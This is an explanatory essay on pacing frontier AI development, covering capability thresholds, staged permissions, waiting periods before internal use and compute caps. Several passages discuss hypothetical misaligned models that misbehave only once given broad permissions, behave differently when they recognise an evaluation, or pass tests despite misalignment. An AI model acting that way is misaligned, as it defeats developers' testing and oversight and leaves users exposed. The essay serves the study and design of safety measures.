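In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A capability threshold can trigger stronger protection in time only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it.

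### When safe early stages do not represent later ones

A model that behaves well with few permissions may behave differently once it controls money, computer systems or other models, even if it isn't being deceptive. For example, if an agent has never been allowed to delete files, there is no record of how careful it would be when deleting them.

Deception would make the problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks before launch that a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of misbehaving often enough for the early stages to reveal it, and a 5% chance of misbehaving only once it has broad permissions. If the model passes the early stages, the chance that it is safe rises to 94%. The chance that it will misbehave once it has broad permissions also rises, from 5% to 5.9%, because the early stages rule out only the 15% case. Another million safe cases with narrow permissions would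 leave the 5.9% unchanged.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies a related problem for systems such as nuclear reactor protection software. Ordinary reliability calculations treat each run as independent, but an assessor may suspect that the outcomes are linked. If θ is the probability that the software is fault-free and φ the probability the assessor gives to linked outcomes, confidence that the failure rate is below *b* can't rise above

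θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ),

however many runs succeed. With θ at 50%, φ at 10% and *b* at one in 10,000, the ceiling is about 83%. If the assessor is sure that the software has some fault, more successful runs can eventually lower their confidence. Even a system with a very low failure rate would have failed at some point in a long enough series of independent runs, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the runs weren't independent.

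A developer could test the model in simulated high-stakes situations. That works only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises a simulation as it does in real use, and Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its report. The developer could instead grant the broader permissions in a small random share of real sessions. This gives direct evidence about the later stage, but it is acceptable only if the developer can contain or reverse the worst thing the model might do with those permissions.

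### The case for continuing in small steps

Within a model family, a developer can release frequent small updates instead of rare large ones. At the current trend, each monthly update would increase task length 1.2-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for a quarterly one. Fine-tuned versions also provide the intermediate steps that the token calculation requires. The developer still has to compare each update with an early baseline, because small losses add up, and has to divide its error rate among more tests. Every update needs its own test because a small amount of training can cause a large change in behaviour.

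The developer can instead keep the model fixed and add permissions one at a time. An agent might first be allowed to read files, then edit them, then run programs, then spend money. At each stage the developer knows exactly what has changed, can list most of the new actions and can withdraw the permission if something goes wrong. Because the model stays the same, evidence about it also accumulates across stages. This is the closest a frontier developer can come to the certified loop, although safe use of one permission is still weak evidence about the next.

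Time is the main constraint on this approach. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, which leaves room for only two one-month stages before a new model arrives. A developer could keep the older model in sensitive roles for longer and use the new one where mistakes do little harm. Users in the sensitive roles would then have a less capable model with a longer track record.

Replaying old conversations through a new model, as OpenAI does, can speed up the early part of every stage. It works least well for testing new abilities, because people tend not to ask a model for things it can't do.

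Developers also argue that repeated testing and release help them find and correct problems. In one such procedure, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2025, a developer that sees signs of misalignment in tests looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Once the system appears well aligned, the developer starts to use and release it while monitoring it closely.

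This procedure can correct faults that the tests detect, but repeating it gives other faults more chances to get through. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, and the tests miss the problem 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that a misaligned model passes within five attempts is 41%. Changing plans if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, as in the blog's version, is a partial safeguard. Fresh tests for each attempt would also help.

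### Waiting before a model does research

Several authors propose to slow the steps down so that evidence can catch up. They focus on internal use, because a model that helps to build its successor can shorten the time until the next jump. Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would require a minimum wait before a developer may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The proposal works like this:

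1. The developer saves versions of the model throughout training. For each version it may want to use, it sends an independent auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights.
2. The developer tests that version for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90.
3. Only then may it use the version internally for other work.

The rule would apply to a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version to respond to a specific incident. Training could continue during the wait. Wang argues that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate unused.

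In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

The expected delays from waiting periods are modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates them with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found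 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. On the METR trend, a model 60 days older has a time horizon about a third shorter, and one 14 days older has a horizon less than a tenth shorter.

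For certification, what the developer learns during the wait matters more than how long the wait delays superintelligence. A wait sets the length of a stage but not the amount or quality of evidence it must produce. Wang expects that the wait will need to get longer because problems involving memory, long tasks or many cooperating models take longer to find.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require at least 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. Public users would produce a much more varied log than employees do. The proposal also puts lower-stakes use first, since Patel considers building the next model the most dangerous use. But some members of the public would try to misuse the model, and Patel accepts that developers need time to build safeguards against them. A public release also takes work on classifiers,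 interfaces and legal questions that a company could avoid by keeping the model internal.

Delaying only the public release can let a model's capabilities get further ahead of the evidence about its behaviour. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can keep using the model to build a stronger one, while new evidence about the model's behaviour comes only from inside the company or from a few selected users.

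### Smaller jumps and conditions tied to evidence

A regulator could also limit the size of each jump. If each stage lasted three months and a new model's time horizon could be at most 1.2 times that of the last model to complete a stage, time horizons would roughly double in a year instead of growing tenfold. Developers would have to train or release intermediate models that they might otherwise skip. Current measurements are also far too coarse to enforce such a limit, since the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end.

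A limit on the resources that produce the jumps would be easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would verify it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself) by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining such a cap with a delay on using new models for research, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has longer-term benefits. A compute cap leaves more time for each stage, but a single training run could still produce a large jump.

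The approach most like certification lets a model proceed only when the evidence for its safety is good enough, however long that takes. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, so dangerous models could proceed with official approval. Westover also argues that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late, since thieves could steal a company's discoveries even if it never deployed the model.

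In its October review, METR judged the risk low but did not find the evidence adequate to rule out misalignment, which supports the first objection. The models would have had to wait under a rule that requires such evidence, but could have proceeded under one that accepts a best guess. The choice between these rules probably matters more than the length of any waiting period.

### Costs and objections

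Slower steps delay the benefits of better models, such as medical research and defences against attacks. A country or company that slows down alone may also lose its lead. Amodei gives both reasons for opposing a halt, and believes developers can build AI safely if they slow down at the most dangerous stage.

Lifland considers this too little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to prepare for slower progress.

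The opposite objection is that a long pause might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. The post treats never developing superintelligence as worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. This argument is much weaker against a wait of 14 or 90 days, during which companies can keep training models and selling existing ones.
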